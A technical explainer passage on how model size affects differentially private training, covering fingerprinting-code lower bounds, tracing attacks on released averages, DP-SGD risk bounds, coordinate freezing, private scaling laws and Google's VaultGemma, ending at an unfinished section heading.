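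The obvious defence is to add Gaussian noise to every average. If the noise has standard deviation s, the separation falls to √p/√(n + n²s²). With 1,000 people and 10,000 attributes, s = 0.095 reduces the separation to one standard deviation. With a million attributes, this takes s = 1, which makes the release useless because the averages lie between −1 and 1. For large p, the noise needed on each average is about √p/n.

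### Fingerprinting codes and a limit on every algorithm

Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013) proved in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* that no private algorithm releases averages much better than adding Gaussian noise does, so switching methods would not help much. Their proof uses fingerprinting codes, a tool from copyright protection.

A film distributor can hide a different string of bits, called a codeword, in each customer's copy. Several customers might combine their copies into a pirated version with a mixed codeword. The usual assumption is that the pirated copy keeps every bit that all their codewords share. A fingerprinting code comes with a tracing procedure that uses the mixed codeword to identify at least one of the pirates and almost never accuses an innocent customer. Gábor Tardos constructed codes that work even if all n customers collude,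 with codewords of roughly n² bits.

Bun and colleagues turn such a code into an attack on any algorithm that releases accurate averages:

1. Give each of n people a codeword of p bits as their record.
2. Let the algorithm publish the p averages, each within 1/3 of the truth.
3. Round every published average to 0 or 1. If everyone has a 1 in some position, the true average is 1, the published value is at least 2/3 and the rounded bit is 1. The same holds for 0, so the rounded string is a valid pirated codeword.
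4. Run the tracing procedure on it. It usually names one of the n people, so there must be someone whom it names with a probability of the order of 1/n or more.
5. Replace that person's record with a blank and repeat. The person is now innocent, so the procedure names them with a probability far below 1/n.

Differential privacy rules out this difference. The first probability may be at most e^ε times the second, plus δ. With a moderate ε and δ far below 1/n, that sum is still far below 1/n. Any algorithm accurate enough for the attack to work is therefore not private.

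Since the codewords have about n² bits, the attack works whenever p is at least about n². A private algorithm that estimates p averages to within 1/3 therefore needs at least √p records, up to logarithmic factors. Without privacy, on the order of log p records are enough to estimate the averages of a population. Steinke and Ullman later improved the lower bound for private algorithms to √(p log(1/δ))/ε records, which Bun and colleagues describe as optimal up to constant factors. When δ = 0, the number of records must grow in proportion to p.

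*Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2015) answers much of the objection that real medical records don't look like codewords. The attacker in the paper doesn't know how the averages were distorted and has only the target's record and one other record from the same population. The attacker computes the score from the previous section for both records and concludes that the target is a member if the target's score exceeds the other record's by more than √(8p ln(1/f)), where f is the acceptable probability of a false accusation.

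The *Exposed!* survey uses a thought experiment to explain why a distorted average still correlates with the records behind it. If everyone has +1 for some attribute, any moderately accurate release exceeds 1/2. If the records are then changed to −1 one at a time, the release must end below −1/2, so it moves by more than 1 over n changes, or more than 1/n per record on average. Over p attributes, the members' scores gain about p/n on average, while the threshold grows only as √p. The attack succeeds once p is on the order of n² ln(1/f).

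The constants are large. If a member's expected advantage is exactly p/n, then with 1,000 people and f = 10⁻⁴ it overtakes the threshold only at about 74 million attributes. The number is this high because the attack tolerates so much distortion with a single reference record. When the averages are accurate to within a and the attacker has roughly 1/a² reference records, Dwork and colleagues' attack needs p to be only on the order of a²n². A release that resists the attack must therefore have an error of about √p/n on each attribute, the same as the Gaussian noise calculated above.

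The theorem requires independent attributes and population averages that are hard to predict. If a curator already knew the population averages, they could publish them as accurate results without revealing anything about the dataset. If every population average were known to be either +1/2 or −1/2, the curator could round each result to the nearer value, and changing one person's data would almost never change the rounded result. The attack is also certain to expose some members but not necessarily all, since a curator could publish exact averages of a small random subsample and leave everyone else untraceable.

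### From averages to trained models

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) extended the limit from averages to training. It considers a model with a weight vector θ of length at most 1 and a loss of −⟨θ, x⟩ on a record x, so the loss falls as θ points more in the direction of x. Each record has p entries of ±1/√p. The best weights point in the direction of the average record, so a private algorithm that found nearly the best weights would reveal the average more accurately than the fingerprinting bound allows.

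For every private algorithm, there is consequently some dataset on which the average training loss exceeds the best possible by at least the order of

√p/(nε).

(Bassily and colleagues sum the loss over all records, so they write √p/ε.) They also give a version of noisy gradient descent that matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for every problem that meets their conditions. With δ = 0, the best rate is p/(nε).

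The rate √p/(nε) holds when the loss is convex in the weights, no record's gradient is longer than some constant L, the weights stay within a region of limited diameter, and δ is well below 1/n. It is in units of L times that diameter. If the loss also curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the rate improves to its square, p/(n²ε²).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping the excess risk at 0.01 with 100,000 records requires an ε of about 0.1 for 10,000 parameters and 1 for a million. For a fixed error, then, ε must grow as √p. This agrees with the earlier formula, in which ρ grows as p, because ε is proportional to √ρ at small budgets.

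The rate becomes vacuous when √p/(nε) reaches 1, because it then permits an excess risk of L times the diameter, which no choice of weights can exceed. For 100,000 records and ε = 1, this happens at 10 billion parameters. The algorithm's guarantee becomes vacuous at a much smaller size because it contains an additional factor of log²(n/δ). At δ = 10⁻⁶ that factor is about 640, and if the remaining constant were 1, the guarantee would be vacuous from about 24,000 parameters. Between these two sizes, the theorems give little information about how well a private model will do.

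The excess risk discussed so far is measured on the training data. On new data, even a non-private model has an error of about 1/√n, because it has seen only a sample. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) recounts that the best private excess risk on new data is, up to logarithmic factors, the larger of the non-private risk and the private excess risk on the training data. Privacy therefore becomes the main source of error when √p/(nε) exceeds 1/√n, which happens when p exceeds ε²n. At ε = 1, this threshold is p = n, above which a model is over-parameterised. With 100,000 records and ε = 1, the sampling error 1/√n is 0.003, while the privacy term √p/(nε) is 0.001 for a model with 10,000 parameters, 0.01 for a million and 0.32 for a billion.

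*On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for some convex problems, any algorithm that beats the best DP accuracy by enough exposes training records to an attacker. The privacy loss in these problems is therefore not just a result of DP's demanding definition. If an algorithm's excess risk r is below the best private one by a factor of about log²n, an attacker can identify on the order of 1/r² training records. Learning to that accuracy takes about 1/r² records, so an algorithm that uses its data efficiently exposes a constant fraction of them.

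This does not extend to all learning problems. Voitovych and colleagues give the example of threshold classifiers, which label a number according to whether it exceeds a cut-off. No differentially private algorithm can learn them in general, yet an attacker can trace only a small fraction of a large training set. So an algorithm can fail to meet the definition of differential privacy without exposing many training records.

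### When gradients grow with the model

The rate √p/(nε) treats L and the diameter as constants, but in many models one or both change with size. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*, examine this for the random features model, a two-layer network that trains only its second layer and keeps its first random and fixed. They calculate that once p reaches n, the upper limits on excess risk from earlier theorems are of order 1/ε at best. For ε around 1, that is no better than a model that always outputs zero. The actual risk may be below these limits, and they prove that private training of this model can do far better under certain conditions.

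In linear regression, the penalty can be much steeper than √p. Nishikawa, Takakura and Hasegawa (2026), in *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise*, study full-batch DP-SGD on inputs of length √p, with one weight per input value. They prove that the expected squared distance between the trained and the true weights is at least of the order of

p/n + min(p³ ln(1/δ)/(ε²n²), 1).

The first term is the ordinary error from estimating p weights from n records, and the second is the error added by privacy. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with 100,000 records and ε = 1, the second term becomes the larger one at about 316 parameters. At around 2,150 parameters, it reaches 1, which is comparable to the error of setting every weight to zero.

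The p³ factor comes partly from an assumption about clipping. The squared length of the noise is proportional to pC², and the theorem requires the clipping threshold C to be at least of order p, which gives p³. In this setting, gradients at the start of training can be about p long, but a typical one has a length of only about √p. By the same arithmetic, setting C near the typical length would reduce the privacy term to order p²/(ε²n²), but it would also clip the longer gradients. The theorem does not cover that choice, so it does not show how much of the penalty a developer could avoid by lowering C.

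## When do extra parameters cost nothing?

Extra parameters do not reduce a model's accuracy when the noise added to them leaves its predictions unchanged. DP-SGD adds noise in every direction the weights can move, but the loss may depend on only a few of those directions. For some models, researchers have proved excess-risk bounds that depend on the rank of the data or the data dimension d instead of the parameter count p.

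### Noise in directions the data don't use

The simplest case is a generalised linear model, in which the prediction for a record x depends on the weights θ only through the weighted sum ⟨θ, x⟩. Linear regression and logistic regression (which predicts a yes-or-no label) are both examples. The gradient for a record is a multiple of x, so every gradient lies in the space that the n records span. The dimension of that space is the rank of the data, which cannot exceed n or p.

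If training adds a noise vector z that is perpendicular to every record x, then ⟨θ + z, x⟩ = ⟨θ, x⟩ and the training loss stays the same. Gaussian noise with standard deviation s on each of p coordinates has an expected squared length of ps², but the part inside the span of the records has an expected squared length of only rs², where r is the dimension of that span. With 1,000 records and a million parameters, r is at most 1,000, so on average at most a thousandth of the noise's squared length can affect the training loss.

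In 2014, Prateek Jain and Abhradeep Thakurta proved a bound without p for these models. As Bombari and Mondelli summarise it, the excess risk on new data is at most of the order of L‖θ*‖/(ε√n), where L is the maximum length of a record's gradient and ‖θ*‖ is the length of the best weight vector. Jain and Thakurta studied algorithms that add noise to either the finished weights or the loss function, and both types need a convex loss to guarantee privacy.

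Song, Steinke and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, proved a tighter bound for gradient descent with Gaussian noise. Up to a factor of √log(1/δ), the excess risk on the training data is at most

L‖θ*‖√rank/(nε).

Their proof is short:

1. Measure the distance from the current weights to the best weights only within the span of the records.
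2. A step with learning rate η reduces the squared distance by at least 2η times the current excess loss, because the loss is convex.
3. The step also adds at most η²(L² + rank × s²) on average. Noise outside the span adds nothing to this distance.
4. Sum over all the steps and choose η to balance the two effects.

With 100,000 records, ε = 1 and L‖θ*‖ = 1, Jain and Thakurta's bound is about 0.003 regardless of the data's rank. Song and colleagues' bound is 0.0001 for data of rank 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The two bounds agree when the rank equals the number of records.

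This doesn't contradict the √p/(nε) lower bound of Bassily and colleagues, which applies when the weights must stay within a bounded region. In the example they use to prove the bound, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so it has no minimum without that limit. The limit also makes the perpendicular noise harmful. If noise pushes the weights outside the region, the algorithm has to pull them back, which shrinks the useful components along with the useless ones.

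The rank bound can't be improved much either. Song and colleagues used fingerprinting codes to construct datasets on which every private algorithm has an excess risk of this order. In their setting, parameters can be added without increasing this risk only if they don't raise the rank, or if the rank has already reached n.

For a generalised linear model, clipped gradient descent minimises a modified convex loss, and the rank bound holds for that loss. But if the clipping norm C is too small, the minimum of the modified loss can be far from the minimum of the original. Song and colleagues give a logistic regression problem with L = 1 in which any C below 1/4 leaves an excess risk that more data cannot remove. They also show that for classifiers with three or more classes, clipped gradients don't generally correspond to any single loss function, so the argument doesn't carry over to ordinary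 neural networks.

To test the prediction, they trained a logistic regression classifier on Cod-RNA, a dataset of RNA sequences, after padding every record with features that were always zero. Each new feature adds a weight, and DP-SGD adds noise to it, but the weight has no effect on any prediction. At ε ≈ 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, test accuracy stayed level as features were added when the noise was Gaussian, but fell when it came from a Gamma distribution. The length of the noise vector grows in proportion to p in the usual form of Gamma noise, compared with √p for Gaussian noise, so the useful weights receive more noise too.

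The experiment isolates the mechanism well, but it is the most favourable case possible, because enlarging a real network adds parameters that affect predictions.

### Gradients that shrink gradually

Real gradients seldom lie entirely within a small subspace. In *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) replace the rank with a condition on how quickly the gradient shrinks across directions. For each k, they remove the gradient's component in the best k-dimensional subspace and define G_k as the greatest length that remains. G₀ is the greatest length of the whole gradient, and in Song and colleagues' setting G_k is zero once k reaches the rank.

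If the loss is convex and G_k is at most G₀/k^c for some c above 1/2, the excess training loss is at most of the order of

G₀D · (√log(1/δ)/(nε))^(2c/(1+2c)),

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. For 100,000 records, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶, c = 1 and G₀D = 1, this comes to about 0.001, which is less than the ordinary sampling error of 0.003.

The threshold of 1/2 comes from how far noise moves the weights, a distance proportional to √k over k directions. Even a very small gradient can matter over a long distance, so the gradient in the remaining directions has to shrink faster than 1/√k. Li and colleagues divide the directions into blocks that double in size, multiply the gradient by the distance in each block, and add up the results. The sum stays bounded as p grows only if c is above 1/2.

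The number of training steps does depend on p. The theorem uses on the order of n² + p log²p steps, each on one record. For 100,000 records, the n² term alone is 10 billion steps, or 100,000 passes through the data, far more than developers normally run.

Li and colleagues also examined gradients from language models during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a new task. Most of the variation in these gradients lay along a few directions, the top principal components. This may help explain why large models can tolerate private fine-tuning, but it doesn't prove that explanation, because language models have non-convex losses and the theorem needs subspaces that work for every setting of the weights.

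### Privacy for free with random features

For the random features model, neither of these bounds falls below order 1/ε once p is larger than n. A record's gradient is about √p long, even with a loss chosen to keep gradients short, and the best weight vector is about √(n/p) long. The product of these lengths is about √n, which cancels the √n in Jain and Thakurta's bound. Song and colleagues' bound is no better because the rank is at least n.

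Bombari and Mondelli obtained a much stronger result by analysing the path the weights follow during training. The model's fixed first layer uses random weights and a non-linear function φ to turn each record into p features, so a developer can increase p without changing the data dimension d. This is impossible in ordinary linear regression, which has one weight for each input value.

They compare full-batch private gradient descent with ordinary gradient descent run to convergence on the same model. With high probability, the difference in test loss is at most of the order of

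d/(nε) + √(d/n) + √(n/d^(3/2)),

up to logarithmic factors. There is no p in this expression. The theorem requires the following:

- **Number of records.** n must be much larger than d and much smaller than d^(3/2).
- **Number of parameters.** p must be at least of the order of n². There is no upper limit of practical importance.
- **Privacy budget.** ε must be much larger than d/n, with some logarithmic factors. It can still approach zero as n/d grows.
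- **Data.** The inputs must have light tails and vary substantially in every direction, and the labels must be bounded.
- **Non-linearity.** φ can be an odd function such as tanh, but the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, does not qualify.

The parameter count cancels because larger models need less training time. A feature vector has length about √p, so the clipping norm and the noise must grow as √p. But the longer gradients make the model learn faster, so training can stop after a time proportional to d/p. By then, each weight has accumulated noise of about √p · (d/p)/(nε), or d/(nε√p). A prediction combines this noise with a feature vector of length √p, so the noise changes the prediction by about d/(nε), which is the first term of the bound.

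The other two terms are the penalty for stopping training early. The features have d especially strong directions, and training converges in these before it stops. In the remaining directions, the private model still differs from the non-private one, but under the theorem's conditions this has little effect on its predictions.

Bombari and Mondelli attribute the result to a surplus of records. When n is between d and d^(3/2), more data hardly improves the non-private model's test error. About d records are enough to reach that plateau, and the rest can be used to average out the privacy noise. Similar plateaus exist for larger datasets, between d^l and d^(l+1) records for each whole number l, and they expect private training to match the non-private error there too. Near the end of a plateau, the non-private error drops sharply again, and they leave open whether the private error drops as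 quickly.

"Free" therefore means free compared with a model that has stopped benefiting from more data. The result also concerns very large problems. Bombari and Mondelli cite CIFAR-10 as a dataset of roughly the right shape, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072. At ε = 1, the three terms are 0.06, 0.25 and 0.54, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their sum of 0.85 is not negligible, since a model that always outputs zero has an error of order 1. More records reduce the second term but raise the third. The two are equal at n = d^(5/4), where each is d^(−1/8), so both would fall to 0.1 only at a data dimension of 100 million.

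Their experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 50,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, with ε = 1 and δ = 1/n. As they increased p from about 10⁴ to 10⁷, test accuracy rose until p was around 10⁵, then levelled off and did not decline. In another experiment, they fixed the width at 1,000 hidden units and varied the number of records. Non-private accuracy rose quickly and flattened, while private accuracy started very low and approached it as the data grew.

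The MNIST networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. The number of records, 50,000, exceeds d^(3/2), which is about 22,000 for pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and the networks have fewer than n² parameters, which would be 2.5 billion. Training also adjusted both layers, not just the second. The results suggest that the benefit extends beyond the random features model, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

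When Bombari and Mondelli tuned the clipping norm and the number of training steps for best performance, the best number of steps fell as p rose. When they plotted test loss against training time multiplied by p/d, the curves for random features models of different sizes coincided. A developer could use this rule to tune a small model of this kind and transfer the settings to a large one. Keeping the number of steps unchanged could make the larger model look worse than it would with tuned settings.

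The theorem doesn't cover data that vary very little in some directions. The gap between the d strong directions and the rest may then disappear, and Bombari and Mondelli expect the bound to get worse. This is a serious restriction for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

### As many weights as records

The surplus disappears when d grows as fast as n. *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (Dwork, Tankala and Zhang, 2025) studies this proportional regime, in which d/n approaches a fixed number as both increase. Genetic datasets, for example, often have at least as many measurements per person as people.

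Earlier bounds are of little use when the number of records, n, is proportional to d. The best known private algorithm for linear regression needs a number of records proportional to d, but the constant is unspecified, so its guarantee may be no better than that of a model with every weight at zero. Dwork and colleagues therefore calculate the error itself, including the constants.

Their main example is robust linear regression, which limits the influence of records with large errors. There is one weight per input value, so p = d. The algorithm adds a random linear term of strength ν to the loss, along with a penalty on large weights, and then finds the minimum. Let γ = p/n, and let u² be the variance of the noise in the labels. When both the penalty and the limit on large errors become negligible, the squared error on new records for γ below 1 approaches

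γu²/(1 − γ) + γ²ν²/(1 − γ)³.

The first term would be there even without privacy, and the second comes from the random term. The table gives both for u² = ν² = 0.04 and true weights whose squares average 1. It also includes a case with more weights than records, for which Dwork and colleagues give separate formulas. A model with all its weights at zero would have an error of 1.

| Weights per record (γ) | Error without privacy | Error added by privacy noise |
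|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.54 | unlimited |

The privacy noise adds little error when there are ten records per weight, but it makes the model useless when there is close to one. The table holds the noise fixed, but not the privacy budget. That budget is guaranteed to be finite only if the algorithm keeps some penalty and some limit on large errors. A penalty also keeps the error finite when there are more weights than records (p > n).

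The last row shows the harm that noise can do in directions the training data don't use. When there are more weights than records, the training loss is flat in some directions. The random term gives those directions a slope, and without a penalty the minimum moves off to infinity. Predictions on the training records get only slightly worse, with a squared error of 0.08 at γ = 2. But new records usually have components in the same directions, so their predictions can be very far off.

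Padding with zeros avoids this problem because new records have zeros in the same places. In the random features model, stopping early keeps the noise small in every direction. Extra parameters that create flat directions in the training loss are therefore harmless only if new records also have no component in those directions, or if the algorithm keeps the weights from drifting far along them.

### Training fewer coordinates

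A developer can also keep a large model and train only part of it. If training changes k coordinates instead of p, the squared length of the noise falls by a factor of p/k. The difficulty is that the developer must either choose the k coordinates or directions without using the private data, or count that use against the privacy budget.

Subspace projection usually relies on public data. The developer computes gradients on public records, finds the k directions that capture most of them, and projects the private gradients onto those directions before adding noise. Song and colleagues note that two such methods from 2020 extend dimension-free bounds to more general convex problems, but both need public data to identify the subspace. If the public records differ too much from the private ones, the projection discards useful parts of the gradient.

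To use low-rank adapters, the developer freezes a weight matrix in a pretrained model and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, adapters of rank 8 have 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. With 256 times fewer parameters, the noise vector is 16 times shorter at the same noise level per coordinate. The approach works only if the frozen weights already contain most of what the task needs. It may also be unnecessary, since Li and colleagues point out that private fine-tuning of all the weights need not do much worse than private fine-tuning of a small part of them.

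Zhang and Xie's June 2026 method needs neither public data nor a pretrained model. They argue that suitable public data are often missing where privacy matters most, for instance in medicine and finance. Their method has two phases:

1. Train all p parameters with DP-SGD for a short time. For each coordinate, average the squares of the noisy gradients and subtract the known variance of the noise. In a simplified model with a fixed gradient, this gives an unbiased estimate of the squared gradient.
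2. Keep the k coordinates with the highest scores and freeze the rest. Continue with DP-SGD, clipping and adding noise only on the k coordinates.

Choosing the coordinates uses no additional privacy budget, because the scores depend only on gradients that already contain noise. But the first phase uses part of the budget, which leaves less for the second. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, the best split Zhang and Xie tried gave the first phase 30% of the epochs and a nominal 30% of the budget.

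Zhang and Xie's test for a single parameter also applies to the whole frozen set. Freezing helps a step if the discarded part of the gradient is shorter than the noise removed. Gradients are often concentrated enough to pass this test. In one of Zhang and Xie's measurements, the top 10% of coordinates held 86.4% of the squared gradient.

Even a random choice can help. Freezing a random 60% of coordinates loses 60% of the squared gradient on average and removes 60% of the squared noise, so it pays whenever the noise vector is longer than the gradient. The CIFAR-10 accuracies show how much of the improvement comes from freezing alone:

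| Privacy budget | All coordinates | Random selection | Selection by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 55.2% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| ε = 3 | 60.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| ε = 8 | 68.5% | 72.3% | 72.8% |

At ε = 1, random selection accounts for 8.0 of the 9.2 percentage points gained. Zhang and Xie's theory implies that scores become less reliable as the privacy noise grows, but scoring added more at ε = 1 than at ε = 8. At every privacy budget, the full method gained less than 1.5 points over training all coordinates on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar benchmark with pictures of clothing.

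The difference was larger in a medical test. Zhang and Xie trained models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs at ε = 8. When all coordinates were trained, the model found only 4% of the patients with the disease. Random selection raised this to 46% and selection by score to 52%, compared with 61% without privacy. Part of the change came from labeling more patients as ill, since the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 98.6% to 74.2% with scoring. The area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the cutoff for labeling a patient ill, rose less, from 61.4% to 68.2%.

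In these comparisons, freezing coordinates improved on Zhang and Xie's own DP-SGD baseline, which was not especially strong. The CIFAR-10 run that Gomez and colleagues analysed reached 81.4% at the same ε and δ, 8.6 points above the best sparse model. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but better training settings may matter more than training fewer coordinates.

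## What have large private training runs shown about model size?

Larger networks can beat smaller ones under DP-SGD when the developer uses enough data, large batches and well-chosen settings. For a fixed amount of computing, though, the best private model is much smaller than the best non-private one. The largest language model known to have been trained privately from scratch has about a billion parameters and performs roughly like a non-private model from 2019.

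### The reversal in image classification

In 2020, simple models seemed to suit private training best. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) passed images through a ScatterNet, a fixed cascade of filters not learned from the data, and trained only a linear model on its output. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, this reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for the best neural network they could train on the raw pixels.

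Tramèr and Boneh ruled out the smaller number of parameters as the reason for the linear model's higher accuracy. The linear model had 155,000 parameters and the network had 551,000, but cutting the network to 168,000 barely changed its accuracy. On MNIST, the linear model was more accurate even though it had more parameters than the network (40,000 versus 26,000).

They attribute the result to learning speed. DP-SGD needs a learning rate about ten times lower than training with clipping but no noise, so that the noise averages out over many small steps. At that low rate, the models learned about equally fast with and without noise. The pixel network learned slowly, and the privacy budget ran out before it caught up with the linear model. More data allows more steps at the same ε, and with about ten times as many images the network overtook it.

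Two years later, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, trained deep networks that beat ScatterNets on the original 50,000 pictures. One reached 81.4% accuracy, in the run that Gomez and colleagues analysed. The previous best at a similar privacy budget was 71.7%, from a nine-layer network. The table compares two of the 2022 networks with the best ScatterNet results. Assuming standard layer sizes, the 16-layer network has about 2.7 million parameters and the 40-layer network about 8.9 million.

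| ε | ScatterNet | 16 layers | 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| 4 | – | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| 8 | – | 79.5% | 81.4% |

The deeper network is more accurate at ε = 2 and above, and at ε = 1 the two are too close to separate. ScatterNet features do best at the tightest privacy budgets, but a linear model on them reaches only about 71% accuracy even without privacy. The best model size therefore depends on the privacy budget. In further experiments, De and colleagues found that the best depth increases with ε.

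Settings mattered far more than size. De and colleagues took the 40-layer network at ε = 8 and improved its training one change at a time, measuring accuracy on pictures they had held back:

| Change | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, batches of 256 | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation, which rescales signals within each picture | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Standardised weights | 71.2% |
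| Gradients averaged over 16 altered copies of each picture before clipping | 78.4% |
| Weights averaged over training steps | 79.7% |

That is a gain of 29 points with practically the same number of parameters. Going from 2.7 to 8.9 million parameters added about two. (Neither team counted the privacy cost of searching for good settings, so the true ε values are somewhat higher than the stated ones.)

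The 81.4% run also shows that a network can learn even when the noise vector is long. With σ = 9.4, batches of 16,384 and 8.9 million parameters, the formula σC√p/B gives a noise vector about 1.7 times as long as the clipping norm.

Private fine-tuning can come close to non-private accuracy when the model is first pretrained on other data. On ImageNet at ε = 8, a network trained from scratch reached 32.4% accuracy, while a larger one pretrained on four billion other images reached 86.7%. The same fine-tuning without privacy reached 88.5%. The privacy guarantee covers only the ImageNet images. De and colleagues also improved their results by increasing model size and pretraining data together, so it is hard to say how much size alone contributed.

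If settings matter this much, large private models may look worse than they are because developers tune them like small ones. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) explains one way this happens. In a layer with m inputs and m outputs, the noise is an m × m matrix that acts in every direction, and its strength, meaning the most it can amplify any signal, grows as √m. The clipped gradient acts in only a few directions, and its strength stays about the same. A popular rule for carrying learning rates from narrow networks to wide ones adjusts for the overall strength of each update. Under DP, that strength is mostly noise, so the useful part of the update shrinks as the network widens, to a quarter of its size in a layer 16 times wider.

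The proposed remedy is to tune the learning rate on a small model, adjusting the noise so that every layer has the same ratio of noise to signal as in the large model. In tests on image networks and GPT-2, learning rates found this way matched or outperformed individually tuned ones.

### The best size for a fixed amount of computing

McKenna and colleagues studied size more systematically by training BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They trained with 18 noise levels and a noiseless baseline for up to 128,000 steps, and tried three learning rates in the noisy runs. From the results, they estimated the loss for other combinations of size, noise and steps. They then used a privacy accountant to calculate the noise required for any choice of ε, dataset and batch size.

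A training run takes about 6 × parameters × tokens processed arithmetic operations. With 10²² operations and data from 100 million people, the best private model has around 10⁸ parameters, compared with 10¹⁰ for the best non-private model. This hundredfold gap is unusually large, but the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. For ε between 1 and 10, good private runs process between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, while the usual advice for non-private training is 20.

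This is because parameters and batch size draw on the same computing budget. Larger batches dilute the noise, but each extra record in a batch requires computing in proportion to the number of parameters, p. McKenna and colleagues compared three runs that used the same amount of computing, each with data from 10 million people. The last column gives √p/B, where B is the batch size. This is the length of the noise relative to the clipping norm when σ = 1.

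| Parameters | Batch size | Steps | √p/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 335 million | 1,295 | 7,500 | 14 |
| 41 million | 15,879 | 5,000 | 0.40 |
| 4.5 million | 283,061 | 2,500 | 0.0075 |

The smallest model needs a larger σ for the same ε, because each record takes part in training about 70 times instead of once. But σ has to grow by far less than the factor of 1,900 between the first row and the last. The first run is close to what non-private scaling laws recommend, and it did very badly at most privacy budgets. None of the three runs was best at every ε, and a well-chosen configuration matched the best of them with a fifth of the compute.

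Larger batches eventually stop helping. McKenna and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that this happens near a batch size of n√(ε/T), where T is the number of steps. With 100 million records, ε = 1 and 16,000 steps, that is about 790,000. Beyond that size, σ has to rise almost as fast as the batch, so the noise on the averaged gradient hardly falls. This is the case in which batch size cancelled out of the earlier privacy-budget formula.

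With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss barely improves beyond roughly 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. A larger model becomes worthwhile only with more people or a larger ε. For a model with a billion parameters, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

All their main runs used batches of 1,024. The results for larger batches are predictions based on the assumption that the loss follows the noise-batch ratio. Google soon had a much larger run to check them against.

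### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion parameters. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as for Gemma 2 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The run took 100,000 steps with σ = 0.614 and an average batch of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. The privacy guarantee for each sequence is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

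The noise vector in this run, with length σC√p/B, was only about 0.04 times as long as the clipping norm C (0.614 × 31,600 / 518,000, where 31,600 is approximately the square root of a billion). That is about 45 times shorter than in the 81.4% image classifier, although VaultGemma has over a hundred times as many parameters. This took a lot of computation. The run processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, well within the range that McKenna and colleagues found for private training.

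Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues refined the scaling laws before choosing these settings, and the final loss was within 1% of the prediction. This supports extrapolating to very large batches, at least for this kind of model.

The benchmark scores show how much private training reduced performance. Gemma 3 1B is a non-private Google model of similar size, and the GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters.

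| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

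VaultGemma scores lower than Gemma 3 on every test, but beats GPT-2 on some. Its ARC-C score is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Its largest relative loss against Gemma 3 is on general-knowledge questions, which require recalling specific facts.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in longer texts. The researchers had models write encyclopaedia articles, split the articles into single claims and checked the claims automatically against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for the largest GPT-2. The Wikipedia articles on these topics postdate GPT-2, so they cannot have been in its training data, whereas VaultGemma's training data probably included them. On AI topics, VaultGemma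 scored well above GPT-2, with 43.2% of claims correct compared with 27.7%.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing its output with the next 50. They counted exact matches and outputs that differed by up to 10%. They found none for VaultGemma, while every non-private Gemma model they tested reproduced some of its training data. Zero matches in a million random samples would put the true rate below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to this way of prompting.

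### What a per-sequence guarantee leaves out

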